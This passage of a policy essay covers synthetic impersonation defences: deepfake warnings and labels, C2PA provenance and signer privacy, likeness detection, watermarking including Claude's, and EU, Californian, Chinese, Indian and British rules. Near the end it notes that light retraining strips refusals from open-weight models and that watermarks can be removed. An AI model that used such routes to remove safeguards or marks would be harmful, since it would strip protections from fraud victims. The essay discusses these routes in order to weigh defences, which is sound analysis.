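The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. Only some of the remaining effect came from people who did not believe the warning. Among the 47 participants who saw the deepfake after either warning and accepted that it was fake, 21 still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty. In the other two experiments, about half of the participants who accepted the warning also still relied on the fake's content. One of those experiments used a different fake, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

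Part of this may be because participants judged the official as they would a murderer in a film, who is guilty in the story even though the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each. The main finding has held up in further tests, though. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) used a fake witness accusing someone else. Across two experiments, a specific warning again only partly reduced the video's effect on judgments of guilt, and undermining the witness's credibility as well did not make the warning work better.

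The general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt, even for the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they spread distrust without identifying any fake. Media campaigns that only remind the public that deepfakes exist may have the same effect.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that policy arguments were equally persuasive with an AI label, a human label or no label. People can have good reason to remain persuaded in such cases, because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A faked confession, however, has no value as evidence once viewers know it is fake, so its continued influence on them is harder to defend.

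These experiments all used posts or recordings. A mother who hears what sounds like her son crying on the phone might well believe an on-screen warning of a "possible synthetic voice" and still be frightened enough to pay. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the results on video give little reason to rely on a warning alone.

### Better displays

No published experiment seems to have tested Young and colleagues' proposal to show the public only high-confidence results. Feng and colleagues' results support the idea indirectly, because "incomplete" and "invalid" notices made people judge genuine items less accurately. However, hiding an invalid result may remove the only sign of tampering.

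In a small first test of showing where a picture was edited, *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) let creators mark the AI-generated regions and explain their purpose, and let viewers blur those regions. The 15 viewers became more aware of partial edits. They also did not automatically trust a picture because its creator had disclosed the edits well, a distinction that participants in other studies failed to make. The results are encouraging but only limited evidence, because the study was small and did not measure accuracy. Extra detail at least seems harmless. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found detailed labels more transparent and were just as willing to engage with the posts.

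Platforms do not yet share a symbol. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* notes that LinkedIn displays a "CR" badge and Meta an "AI info" notice. Young and colleagues urge regulators to back a single mark that people everywhere would interpret the same way. The mark's design may matter less than they hope. Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten designs in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, and all of them led people to believe the content was AI-made, although trust in the label varied. Feng and colleagues found no clear difference in belief or understanding between the icons they tested. Many participants asked for traffic-light colours, but the researchers advise against them for now because a green icon would encourage people to think an intact provenance record means the content is true.

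Wording probably matters more. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) found that labels on misleading AI images reduced belief by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations on average. "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-generated", though Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and the milder "Misleading". A platform that has established that a clip impersonates a minister should therefore say that the minister never said those words. "AI-generated" would also be accurate, but the same label would apply to a harmless cartoon.

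Labelling genuine items may also help. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that, in the earlier fact-checking research, adding "verified" labels to some items removed the extra trust that unlabelled ones had gained. They suggest testing a "human-made" label in the same way. Such a label would need better protection against forged signatures and photographed screens than most cameras now offer.

### Newsrooms, platforms and courts

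A mark that most viewers ignore can still be useful to someone whose job is to check it. In a report on Norwegian newsrooms, Media City Bergen (2025) describes journalists using C2PA to check incoming material and to keep their work attributed to them when it appears on other sites. An editor can treat an invalid record as a reason to telephone the photographer, which a reader cannot do. Young and colleagues similarly propose giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that would confuse the public.

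Platforms can use software to check uploads for a mark and hold back, for example, an advertisement in which a synthetic celebrity recommends an investment club. If the mark is still there at upload, this protects even people who don't understand it or never look at labels.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA alone. Courts can avoid doing so because they have more time than viewers and can demand the original file, the device and testimony from whoever made the recording. Judging by the research on warnings, some jurors who watch a faked confession will probably still be influenced by it after the judge tells them to disregard it. It would be safer for the judge to decide whether a disputed recording is genuine before the jury sees it.

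## What provenance costs in privacy

A court that demands the original file, the device and testimony from whoever made a recording will also learn who that person is. For someone who filmed soldiers firing on a crowd, being identified could be fatal. Details of the time, the place and the phone make the recording more convincing, but they also help the soldiers find the person who made it. A witness therefore often has to choose between signed provenance, which attaches these details, and data minimisation, which withholds them.

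### What a manifest can disclose

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the research group World Privacy Forum, lists details that C2PA software can record, including the make and model of the camera or lens, the time, the exact location, the edits, the editing program and information about the creator. The standard also lets editing software keep a thumbnail of the earlier version, so a photographer who blurs a protester's face may publish the unblurred face inside the manifest. If a checking site displayed such thumbnails, as Young and colleagues recommend, everyone who checked the picture would see that face.

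Most personal details in C2PA provenance data are optional. C2PA does not require a photographer's name or location, and people who want to be named can add a separate identity assertion, which proves they control a particular digital identity. C2PA intends creators to opt in, but the World Privacy Forum warns that products could override this guidance, and users seldom change default settings. Some C2PA users also want creators' names always attached to their work, to protect their rights in it.

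A publisher can later remove some statements, such as the location, from the camera's manifest. An editing program deletes the statement and records the deletion in a new manifest. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers only a hash of the location. Other statements, such as the list of edits, have to stay. Anyone who saved the earlier file still has the location. Leaving byte ranges unprotected is a riskier way to allow deletion, because anyone can alter them. C2PA concedes in its own assessment of harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, that redacted information "may still be accessible" and that governments might abuse the system.

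WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, raised many of these problems in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), before C2PA existed. It helps people film abuses, so it has good reason to want verifiable footage, but it warned that authenticity tools could expose their users to surveillance and that people whose phones were old or had modified software might be unable to use them.

### Hiding the signer

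A signed file can still identify its signer after the name and location are removed, because the signature comes with a certificate. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that C2PA relies on X.509 certificates, the type websites use. If a woman signs her holiday pictures and a protest video with the same certificate, anyone who compares the files can connect them. The issuer can also recognise every certificate it has issued, and a government may be able to force the issuer to name her.

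Paquin, who works on cryptography at Microsoft, compares four remedies. The last column covers how each one affects the tracing of fakes, which he does not discuss.

| Method | Can the public link two files? | Can an issuer trace the signer? | Works with C2PA now? | Accountability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate | Yes | No outside issuer | Yes | Nobody vouches for the signer, who can start again under a new name |
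| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes | The public cannot connect one forger's fakes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No | Nobody can trace a fake to its signer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Only the original signing | Nobody can trace a fake, and revocation may come too late |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who wants credit for a body of work without revealing their name. It is of little use to a witness, because it shows only that the same unknown person signed several files. Google issues a new certificate for every picture taken on the Pixel 10. This stops strangers from linking the pictures, but it protects the owner from Google only if Google keeps no records.

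With BBS signatures, an issuer signs a set of facts about someone, such as that she works for a news agency. She can later prove one of those facts without revealing the rest, and nobody, including the issuer, can connect two of her proofs. C2PA would have to change its standard to support BBS signatures.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Paquin's version, the photographer signs the file normally, and software then replaces the identifying parts of the certificate with a proof. The proof shows that the certificate came from a trusted issuer and was valid when the software processed the file, and that nobody has changed the file since. The camera needs no new kind of key. Paquin has published prototype code for this method and for BBS signatures, but current checking tools cannot read the anonymised files.

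A news agency could use either method to publish a picture as the work of one of its 200 photographers without being able to tell which one, so no court could force it to reveal the name. If only four of them were in the city that day, however, the photographer must be one of those four. The issuer's name can also let readers infer which organisation the signer belongs to, as Paquin pointed out in an earlier note. The newer version can instead prove that the issuer is one of a trusted group.

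Forgers would benefit from the same protection. Suppose Horshack had anonymised his flying pug image before Nikon revoked his certificate. Readers would have seen proof of a valid certificate, and they could not have used the later revocation to work out which anonymised files to reject. Cryptographers can build proofs that a hidden certificate is not on a list of revoked ones, but somebody has to make a new proof each time the list is updated, and a witness in hiding may be unable to. A trusted official who could unmask signers would restore accountability, but a hostile government would put pressure on that official.

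News agencies look like the best place to start using signed provenance, because an agency knows its photographers and its reputation suffers if one of them cheats. When an ordinary phone signs a photo anonymously, no organisation vouches for the photographer.

### Letting a platform search for one's face

In likeness detection, a platform compares the faces in new videos with those of people who have enrolled. This doesn't require a mark in the file, so it can find a fake made with an open-weight model that adds no watermark. To enrol, however, a person has to give the platform an image of their face.

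To enrol with YouTube, a person must be over 18, provide a government identity document and record a short video of their face. YouTube uses the video, and images from the person's own uploads, to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. It then checks each new upload once. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) notes that YouTube does not search older videos. The software has to detect every face in a video, including children's, but YouTube says it immediately discards the data on people who have not enrolled.

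YouTube opened the tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025 and to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026. Stout writes in *Made on YouTube 2026* that all adults can now use it, although Rijo reports that it is not available in every country. The tool was built for faces, but in September YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices later in 2026 to improve the tool's matches. On 4 December YouTube began offering artists a search for imitations of their singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

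When YouTube finds a match, the person can request the video's removal or leave it up. YouTube may refuse to remove it, for instance if it is parody or satire. Since August 2026, a likeness claim can also block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, notes that YouTube has not disclosed how long reviews take or how many disputes succeed.

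Those figures matter because YouTube acknowledges that the tool also finds genuine footage. A politician could claim that an embarrassing real recording was synthetic, and might keep it offline during a review. The identity check stops strangers from filing claims in the politician's name, but it doesn't stop the politician from filing a false one. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that YouTube would not say who was in the pilot, even when asked about President Trump.

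TikTok launched a similar tool worldwide on 20 November 2026 for politicians and accounts with many followers (CP24, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). After an outside company verifies their identity, these users are notified of suspicious videos and accounts, which they can report to TikTok's staff (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). In an earlier test with creators, TikTok said it did not keep identity documents and used facial data only to find and match possible misuse (Net Influencer, *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*).

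Few results are available for YouTube's deepfake tracking tool. In CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025), Amjad Hanif, who runs YouTube's creator products, says that few videos are taken down because most creators look at the matches and decide they don't mind. Agents and rights advocates instead blame confusion and lack of awareness. The tool clearly finds some fakes, since one doctor with 14 million subscribers was using it to review dozens of manipulated videos a week. But Hanif gave no accuracy figures, and even rare errors would be a burden. If a platform scanned ten million uploads a day and wrongly matched one in a million to a particular face, that person would have ten false matches to review every day.

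YouTube keeps the face video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signs in, and deletes them if the person opts out. Critics told CNBC that Google's general privacy policy would allow the company to train AI models on this data. YouTube replied that Google had never done so, and that it would consider clearer wording but not change the policy. Two of the critics advise their clients not to enrol, though both run companies that sell likeness protection. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports that privacy advocates worry more broadly that such tools will make it normal to give biometric data to large platforms.

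A creator with hundreds of videos online gives up little privacy by submitting one more, although doing so creates a new verified link between their face and legal name. A woman who has kept her face off the internet and then becomes the target of a sexual deepfake gives up much more. She would be protected only on YouTube, since TikTok's tool is for public figures.

### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, assumed that AI systems could not appear in person or break modern cryptography. An issuer, such as a government office, would therefore check each person offline and give them one credential.

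The person's phone would use a secret in the credential to calculate a different pseudonym for each website. Somebody who registered twice on one website would get the same pseudonym both times, so the website could limit them to one account. Nobody could connect their pseudonyms on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pooled their records.

The credential proves only that the account holder obtained it as a person and has no second one from the same issuer. It does not prove that the holder is honest or that a person wrote a particular message, since the holder can let an AI system run the account. It could make it harder to create thousands of fake profiles, but it would not have stopped the Arup fraud, because the fraudsters were human and could each have had a credential.

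The best-known deployment is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises and checks that they have not enrolled before. More than ten million people had enrolled by 2025, many in return for cryptocurrency. Spain's data protection authority halted the collection in 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete Kenyans' biometric data. A credential that hides its holder's identity from websites can still require sensitive data at enrolment.

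Using official identity documents might avoid the need for new scans. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* describes software that can prove an existing credential is valid without revealing identifying details such as its exact expiry date. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. In 2024, a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would not prevent others from linking a person's activities, and recommended anonymous credentials such as BBS instead.

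Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people could sell or lose their credentials, that some might be unable to get one, and that issuers could gain too much power. They favour having several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. But if five issuers each give everyone one credential, a person can collect five, and a website that accepts them all can no longer enforce one account each. Poor people may also rent theirs out for a few dollars, so limiting credentials per person makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't eliminate them.

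### Speech without a signature

Paquin expects that platforms may flag or favour media with a verified origin, and compares this to the web's move to encrypted connections. Chrome has marked unencrypted sites as "Not secure" since 2018. If platforms treated recordings the same way, people who could not safely sign their recordings might lose their audience without anyone censoring them. The World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA data can already count against a file when software assesses how much to trust it.

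The effect could be large even if few people avoid signing. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recordings are fake and unsigned, and that 200 of the 9,900 genuine ones come from witnesses too afraid to sign them. If 99% of the other 9,700 are signed, 97 are not. A platform that hid everything unsigned would hide the 100 fakes and 297 genuine recordings. About two-thirds of those 297 would be from the witnesses, who made only about 2% of the genuine recordings.

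However, a website owner can get an encryption certificate without giving a name, and the methods in Paquin's prototype could let photographers sign images with similar privacy. Signing could also help a witness whose government dismisses every embarrassing video as fake. Platforms have little reason to penalise unsigned media today, because so few news images are signed that doing so would suppress nearly all genuine journalism.

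The history of phone call signing gives some support to the fear that provenance systems will lead to mandatory identification. Call signing began as a check on numbers, and the FCC now also wants carriers to record who their customers are. C2PA has no regulator that could require every camera owner to be identified, but a platform or a government could require people to identify themselves before they publish.

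The risk is likely to be greatest when most new phones sign their recordings but anonymous signing is not yet widely available. Until it is, platforms can treat a missing signature as no evidence either way. A newsroom can do more for a witness by checking the unsigned file privately, removing details that would identify its source, and publishing it under the newsroom's own signature.

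## Who pays, who benefits and what the law requires

A newsroom that checks and signs a stranger's footage pays for the work, but most of the benefit goes to its readers and the stranger. Nearly everyone who could make synthetic impersonation harder is in a similar position.

| Actor | Cost of acting | Who gains most | Usual behaviour without a legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone maker | Secure chips, certificates, embarrassment if a forgery gets through | News organisations at first, the public only once most cameras sign | Signs on expensive models |
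| Generator company | Engineering, complaints, customers who switch | People who receive the output | Large companies mostly mark, small apps mostly do not |
| Platform | Detectors, and less attention for striking posts | Viewers | Labels unevenly and deletes metadata |
| Phone carrier | New equipment, awkward questions to paying customers | People on other networks | Signs unevenly |
| Bank | Staff time, customers annoyed by delays | The customer who would have lost the money | Carries out payments that customers authorise |
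| Individual | Time, and fewer public posts | The individual and their relatives | Does little, or is exposed by others anyway |

### Why signing and labelling spread slowly

Signing has a network effect. Each signature is more useful when more people sign, because a missing signature becomes suspicious only once nearly all authentic items have one. The first camera makers to sign therefore pay for signatures that give the public almost no information. Platforms have few manifests to preserve, and camera makers know that platforms will probably delete any they add, so each side can reasonably wait for the other.

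The press is an exception, because an agency that checks its own photographers' signatures benefits even if nobody else signs. This helps explain why camera makers started with professional models.

Platforms earn money from attention, and a deepfake can hold attention just as well as a genuine video. A label makes viewers trust a post less, and a platform that labels diligently may seem to contain more fakes than a rival that labels carelessly. Some platforms haven't made even easy improvements, such as checking both places where generators record that AI made a picture.

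Microsoft could act at several points, since it runs both the Copilot assistant and LinkedIn. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, did not commit to applying its own researchers' recommendations across its platforms when *MIT Technology Review* asked him. Farid, who had no part in the Microsoft study, told the magazine that it would be significantly harder to deceive the public if the whole industry adopted the recommendations.

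Individuals do nearly all the work of data minimisation, although others cause much of their exposure. A woman might spend an evening trying to remove her phone number from a data broker that profits from selling it, then have to ask her cousin to take down a wedding video he posted. The companies that profit from this exposure seldom bear its consequences. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, told Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* that people cannot practically erase their voices from the internet, and should perhaps regard the exposure as "a cost of doing business".

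### Voice cloning without a consent check

In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products. Axios reports that four of them let the researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. These products had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed or of limiting customers to cloning their own voices. Four of the six services made custom clones for free.

Consumer Reports recommended that services require a unique spoken consent statement. The customer would have to supply a recording of the speaker reading a particular sentence, which is harder to find online than a recording of ordinary speech. This would inconvenience some honest customers, such as a producer working with a dead narrator's recordings, and they could switch to a less careful rival. Most of the people the check protects are not customers, so the service earns nothing from protecting them.

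A check at one company also does little to stop an impersonator who can use another. He might even have a careless service generate the consent statement, then play it to the strict one. Checking, like signing, is therefore more useful when more competitors do it. Even without a law, two of the six products did better than the others. The test is nearly two years old, and some services may have changed since. ElevenLabs, for example, has adopted Google's watermark, though a watermark does not prevent anyone from making the clone.

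### The reaction to Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, and it gave users no way to turn this off. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act as the reason. The company marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

Users protested within days. Nemecek and colleagues group the objections into four claims: that the watermark worsens the output, especially code; that it secretly identifies the user; that it is useless because anyone can remove it; and that nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complained that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. One user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some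 Claude Users Loudly Revolt* asked why a paying subscriber outside the EU should have their work marked. Within a week, a removal tool on the software site GitHub had more than ten thousand stars, which are similar to bookmarks, although nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

The commercial damage seems to have been much smaller than the public complaints suggested. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises reporting by *Business Insider*, which found dozens of posts from people who said they had cancelled and interviewed four of them. One had paid for a plan that starts at $100 a month. Within days of the announcement, Anthropic said it had seen no overall rise in cancellations, but this is the company's own account and does not rule out a later loss of customers.

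Some of the people who cancelled admitted they did not want clients or teachers to detect their use of AI, according to Gizmodo. Others had more innocent worries. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to tidy a human-written release and ends up with an AI mark on it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable watermark, but a translation will carry one because Claude chooses every word.

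In both cases the subscriber bears the burden, and the benefit goes to a client, teacher or reader who pays Anthropic nothing. A company that marks its text while its rivals do not may lose the customers who most want to hide their use of AI. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided not to release it. In 2024 it gave several reasons, including that even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text, and that detection would be hardest on non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with far less protest, so how many customers a company loses probably also depends on how much attention its announcement gets.

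Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint about quality on two open-weight models, using the open-source version of the same method. The watermark changed prose no more than using a different random seed did. On 364 programming problems, one model's success rate was 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without it, and the other's was 60.7% with it and 63.8% without. The method therefore does little harm to quality, although Anthropic's settings could behave differently. It is also less powerful than its critics feared. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found 39% of marked passages 200 tokens long and under 60% of those 400 tokens long.

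The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs that companies do not have to mark, although Nemecek and colleagues write that the EU's duty covers code like any other text. The argument about code may therefore have been partly unnecessary.

Outsiders cannot check whether a company uses its watermark to track users. The published method stores nothing about the user. But if a company gave each customer a different secret key, it could identify a text's source by finding which key matched, and no test of the text would reveal the practice. Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a person, organisation or chat. Customers have to trust such statements until an accredited auditor inspects how companies manage their keys and companies release matched samples with and without the watermark, as Nemecek and colleagues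 propose. Releasing the samples would take little effort because companies only need to change a setting to produce them.

By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed text watermarks on older models. Some of these models could lose the watermark if a developer changed the settings that control word choice. The company had opened its detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, so an employee who received a suspicious email from "the boss" could not use it.

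### What each law can reach

A legal duty can remove the disadvantage of acting alone, because competitors have to act too. But most of the new rules apply to companies, and a fraudster can ignore a duty to label a fake. The table shows when the main rules took or will take effect and whom they bind.

| Rule | Start | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: refunds for fraud victims | 7 October 2024 | Banks and other payment firms |
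| China: labels and hidden marks | 1 September 2025 | Toolmakers, platforms and users |
| India: labels and hidden marks | 20 February 2026 | Toolmakers and platforms |
| EU: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Toolmakers |
| EU: visible labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Professional users |
| California: hidden marks | 2 August 2026 | Toolmakers |
| California: preserving and showing marks | 1 January 2027 | Large platforms |
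| California: no unmarked generators | 1 January 2027 | Sites that host models |
| California: signing by default | 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and phones |

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to ensure that software can detect the output as synthetic. It also requires "deployers", people and organisations that use AI professionally, to visibly label deepfakes. The European Commission explains that the Act doesn't cover private, non-professional use, such as a person making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. The labelling duty would therefore apply to a career fraudster who fakes a chief executive, but not to a harasser who makes no money from deepfakes. National criminal law may still apply to either of them.

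The Act now goes further for sexual deepfakes. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, describes a ban from 2 December on systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It covers tools built for this purpose, as well as tools that can easily be made to do it and lack reasonable safeguards. The company has to prevent the fake, which protects a victim far better than marking the finished picture. Article 50 requires a voice-cloning service to mark the clone, but not to ask whether the speaker agreed.

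The Commission's Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, tells companies how to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers that sign the code generally have to combine signed, time-stamped metadata with an invisible watermark and offer a free detector. By 2 February 2027 they also have to make their watermark detection interoperable, for example through a shared service or a standard software interface. This could spare people from uploading a suspicious clip to one company's site after another. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, so a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chairman would usually be exempt.

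Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission says in *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* that non-signatories may also receive more requests for information. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. Those 103 include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so the number is a poor guide to how many generators mark their output. They also include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, whose image models many smaller apps use. ElevenLabs and Stability AI are not among them, though a company can comply without signing.

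Small apps were the worst at marking before the law applied, and their makers face the smallest fines. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky explains that for a small or medium-sized company, it is whichever is lower. A voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. The code does reduce such a company's costs by letting it rely on marks added by the supplier of its model.

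Open-weight models leave a larger gap. The duty to mark applies to finished systems, and the European Commission notes that it does not directly bind companies that only provide a model. The developer who builds an app on that model has to add the marks. When an impersonator downloads the model and runs it at home, there is no app developer to add them.

### California's marks, platforms and cameras

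California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*, reports that the state senator behind the Act had worked with EU lawmakers. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden record of their name, the system, the time and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible.

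The legislature rewrote the act within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new version, which took effect on 30 September. It extends the act from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generator open to the public in California, including the small apps that an impersonator is most likely to choose. The legislature also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, which leaves it largely to platforms to tell viewers what the hidden mark contains.

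The bill requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Microsoft's researchers warn that some legal requirements of this kind are impossible to meet, because skilled attackers can strip even the best invisible watermarks. Microsoft has an interest in lighter rules, but the removal experiments support its warning. Legislators acknowledge in the bill's findings, quoted by TechInformed, that "AI provenance technology is still developing". The requirement's practical effect will probably depend on how the words "technically feasible" are interpreted.

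From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute and show users what it contains. They also may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is feasible, according to PolicyRisk. The rule targets the routine deletion of manifests on upload. It applies to social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services, and search engines with more than two million monthly users. LexBlog notes that it excludes telecommunications services, so it will not help a parent who receives a distress call on an ordinary phone line.

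The rule on cameras deals with the network effect by making every manufacturer act at once. New devices will have to embed provenance data by default, and there are few enough manufacturers for the state to check them. But the rule applies only to devices first produced for sale from 2028, and people will keep using their older phones for years, so the share of signed photographs will rise slowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the whole plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling a large portion of real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. This wording encourages the mistake many viewers already make, since a signed photograph of a screen would count as "real". Horvitz has said he has to keep reminding lawmakers that such labels show where something came from, not whether it is true.

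California also goes further than the EU on open-weight models. From January, a site that offers models for download must not knowingly provide a generator that leaves out the required marks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This could make unmarked generators harder to find, though sites have a reason not to look closely because the rule applies only if they know the marks are missing. The rule also doesn't affect copies people already have or stop someone from removing the marking step after downloading.

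The rules on licensing have the same weakness. A provider that knows an identifiable customer has disabled the marks has 72 hours to withdraw permission to use the system or notify the customer, who then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system. But Morrison Foerster points out that providers do not have to monitor their customers. A provider can therefore avoid these duties by not checking.

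The act allows a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. An app that ignored a single duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million, far more than the EU could fine the small start-up in the earlier example.

### China and India

China and India place more duties on platforms and users. China requires generators to add visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. People who post synthetic media must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The authorities can therefore charge an impersonator who strips a label, if they can identify him.

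India also requires labels and embedded metadata. Its largest social media platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. Impersonators will lie, so the rule depends on the same detectors that miss many fakes.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 or California's act. That is unsurprising, since the EU's grace period ended only days ago and national authorities, whose resources vary, will handle most of the enforcement. Indicator's August search for public detectors suggests that regulators could easily find a first case.

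The Biden robocall remains the clearest example of punishment for synthetic impersonation. Axios reports that the FCC used telephone rules to fine both the consultant and the carrier, and also outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls. Investigators had a named consultant and a domestic company to pursue, but they would have neither in a case against a gang that calls from abroad and runs an open-weight model.

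### Refunds from British banks

Britain has put part of the cost of fraud on banks, which can still stop a payment after watermarks and signed provenance have failed. The Payment Systems Regulator requires them to refund people whom fraudsters have tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half. The victim does not have to prove that the caller used AI, so the rule covers cloned voices and human mimics equally.

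Requiring the sending and receiving banks to split refunds can make fraud checks pay for themselves. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 unusual payments while staff ring the customers, at a cost of £10 each, and stops five frauds of £5,000. The calls cost £10,000 and prevent £25,000 in losses. If customers bear their own losses, the bank is £10,000 worse off. If it would have had to refund half, it saves £12,500 and comes out £2,500 ahead. The receiving bank saves the other half, which gives it a reason to close accounts that fraudsters use to collect money. Since late October 2024, British banks have also been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

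Customers who expect a refund may take less care. Banks can therefore refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from most claims. The refund scheme covers bank transfers within Britain by individuals, very small businesses and charities. It would not have covered Arup, and it does not cover a parent who hands cash to a courier or sends money abroad. Fraudsters can steer victims towards those methods.

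## What more capable models change

Britain's refund rule will remain useful as cloning improves, but most of the other defences rely at some point on tasks that models cannot yet do, or cannot do cheaply.

### Less source material and longer conversations

Of the three defences, data minimisation is weakened most by more capable models. Cloning a voice already takes only seconds of clean speech, so the required length cannot fall much further, but models can still become able to use poorer recordings. Noise and music often spoil a sample today, which protects people whose only public recordings are bad ones. A model that copes with noise would remove this protection, even for recordings already online.

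*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trend for faces and prose. A few pictures are enough to make a small add-on file that adapts an image generator to one person's face. A model that accepts long documents can imitate someone's writing style from their public posts, without retraining. An impersonator can therefore keep up one false identity across email, phone and video. An email sent from an executive's hijacked account will also pass the technical checks on the sender, and it won't contain the spelling mistakes that staff learned to look for.

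Withholding addresses and travel plans loses less of its effectiveness as models improve, because a model can't find information that was never recorded. But AI agents can keep searching for longer than fraudsters do, and they can already link many pseudonymous accounts to their owners.

Models can now also hold a spoken conversation, so a simple question that would have exposed the prerecorded Arup video no longer exposes the caller. Automation also makes it profitable to call families with only a few hundred dollars to lose. Suppose a caller on $6 an hour spends 20 minutes on each family and one family in 500 pays. Each success costs $1,000 in wages. If software makes the same call for 20 cents, each success costs $100.

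Calling back and using code words still work, because neither depends on how well a model imitates the son. But a more persuasive model might talk a frightened parent out of checking.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark on the best commercial generator protects people only while the unmarked alternatives are noticeably worse. An impersonator needs only a generator that can fool a worried parent over the phone. Once an open-weight model can do that, progress at the companies that add watermarks makes little difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that capable open-weight models now run on consumer hardware, with no account, no usage log and no company to refuse a request. Light retraining can remove any refusals the developer built in.

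Better models also make watermarks easier to remove. The attack in *Watermarks in the Sand* relies on judging the quality of an output and making small changes that preserve it, and new open-weight models tend to be better at both.

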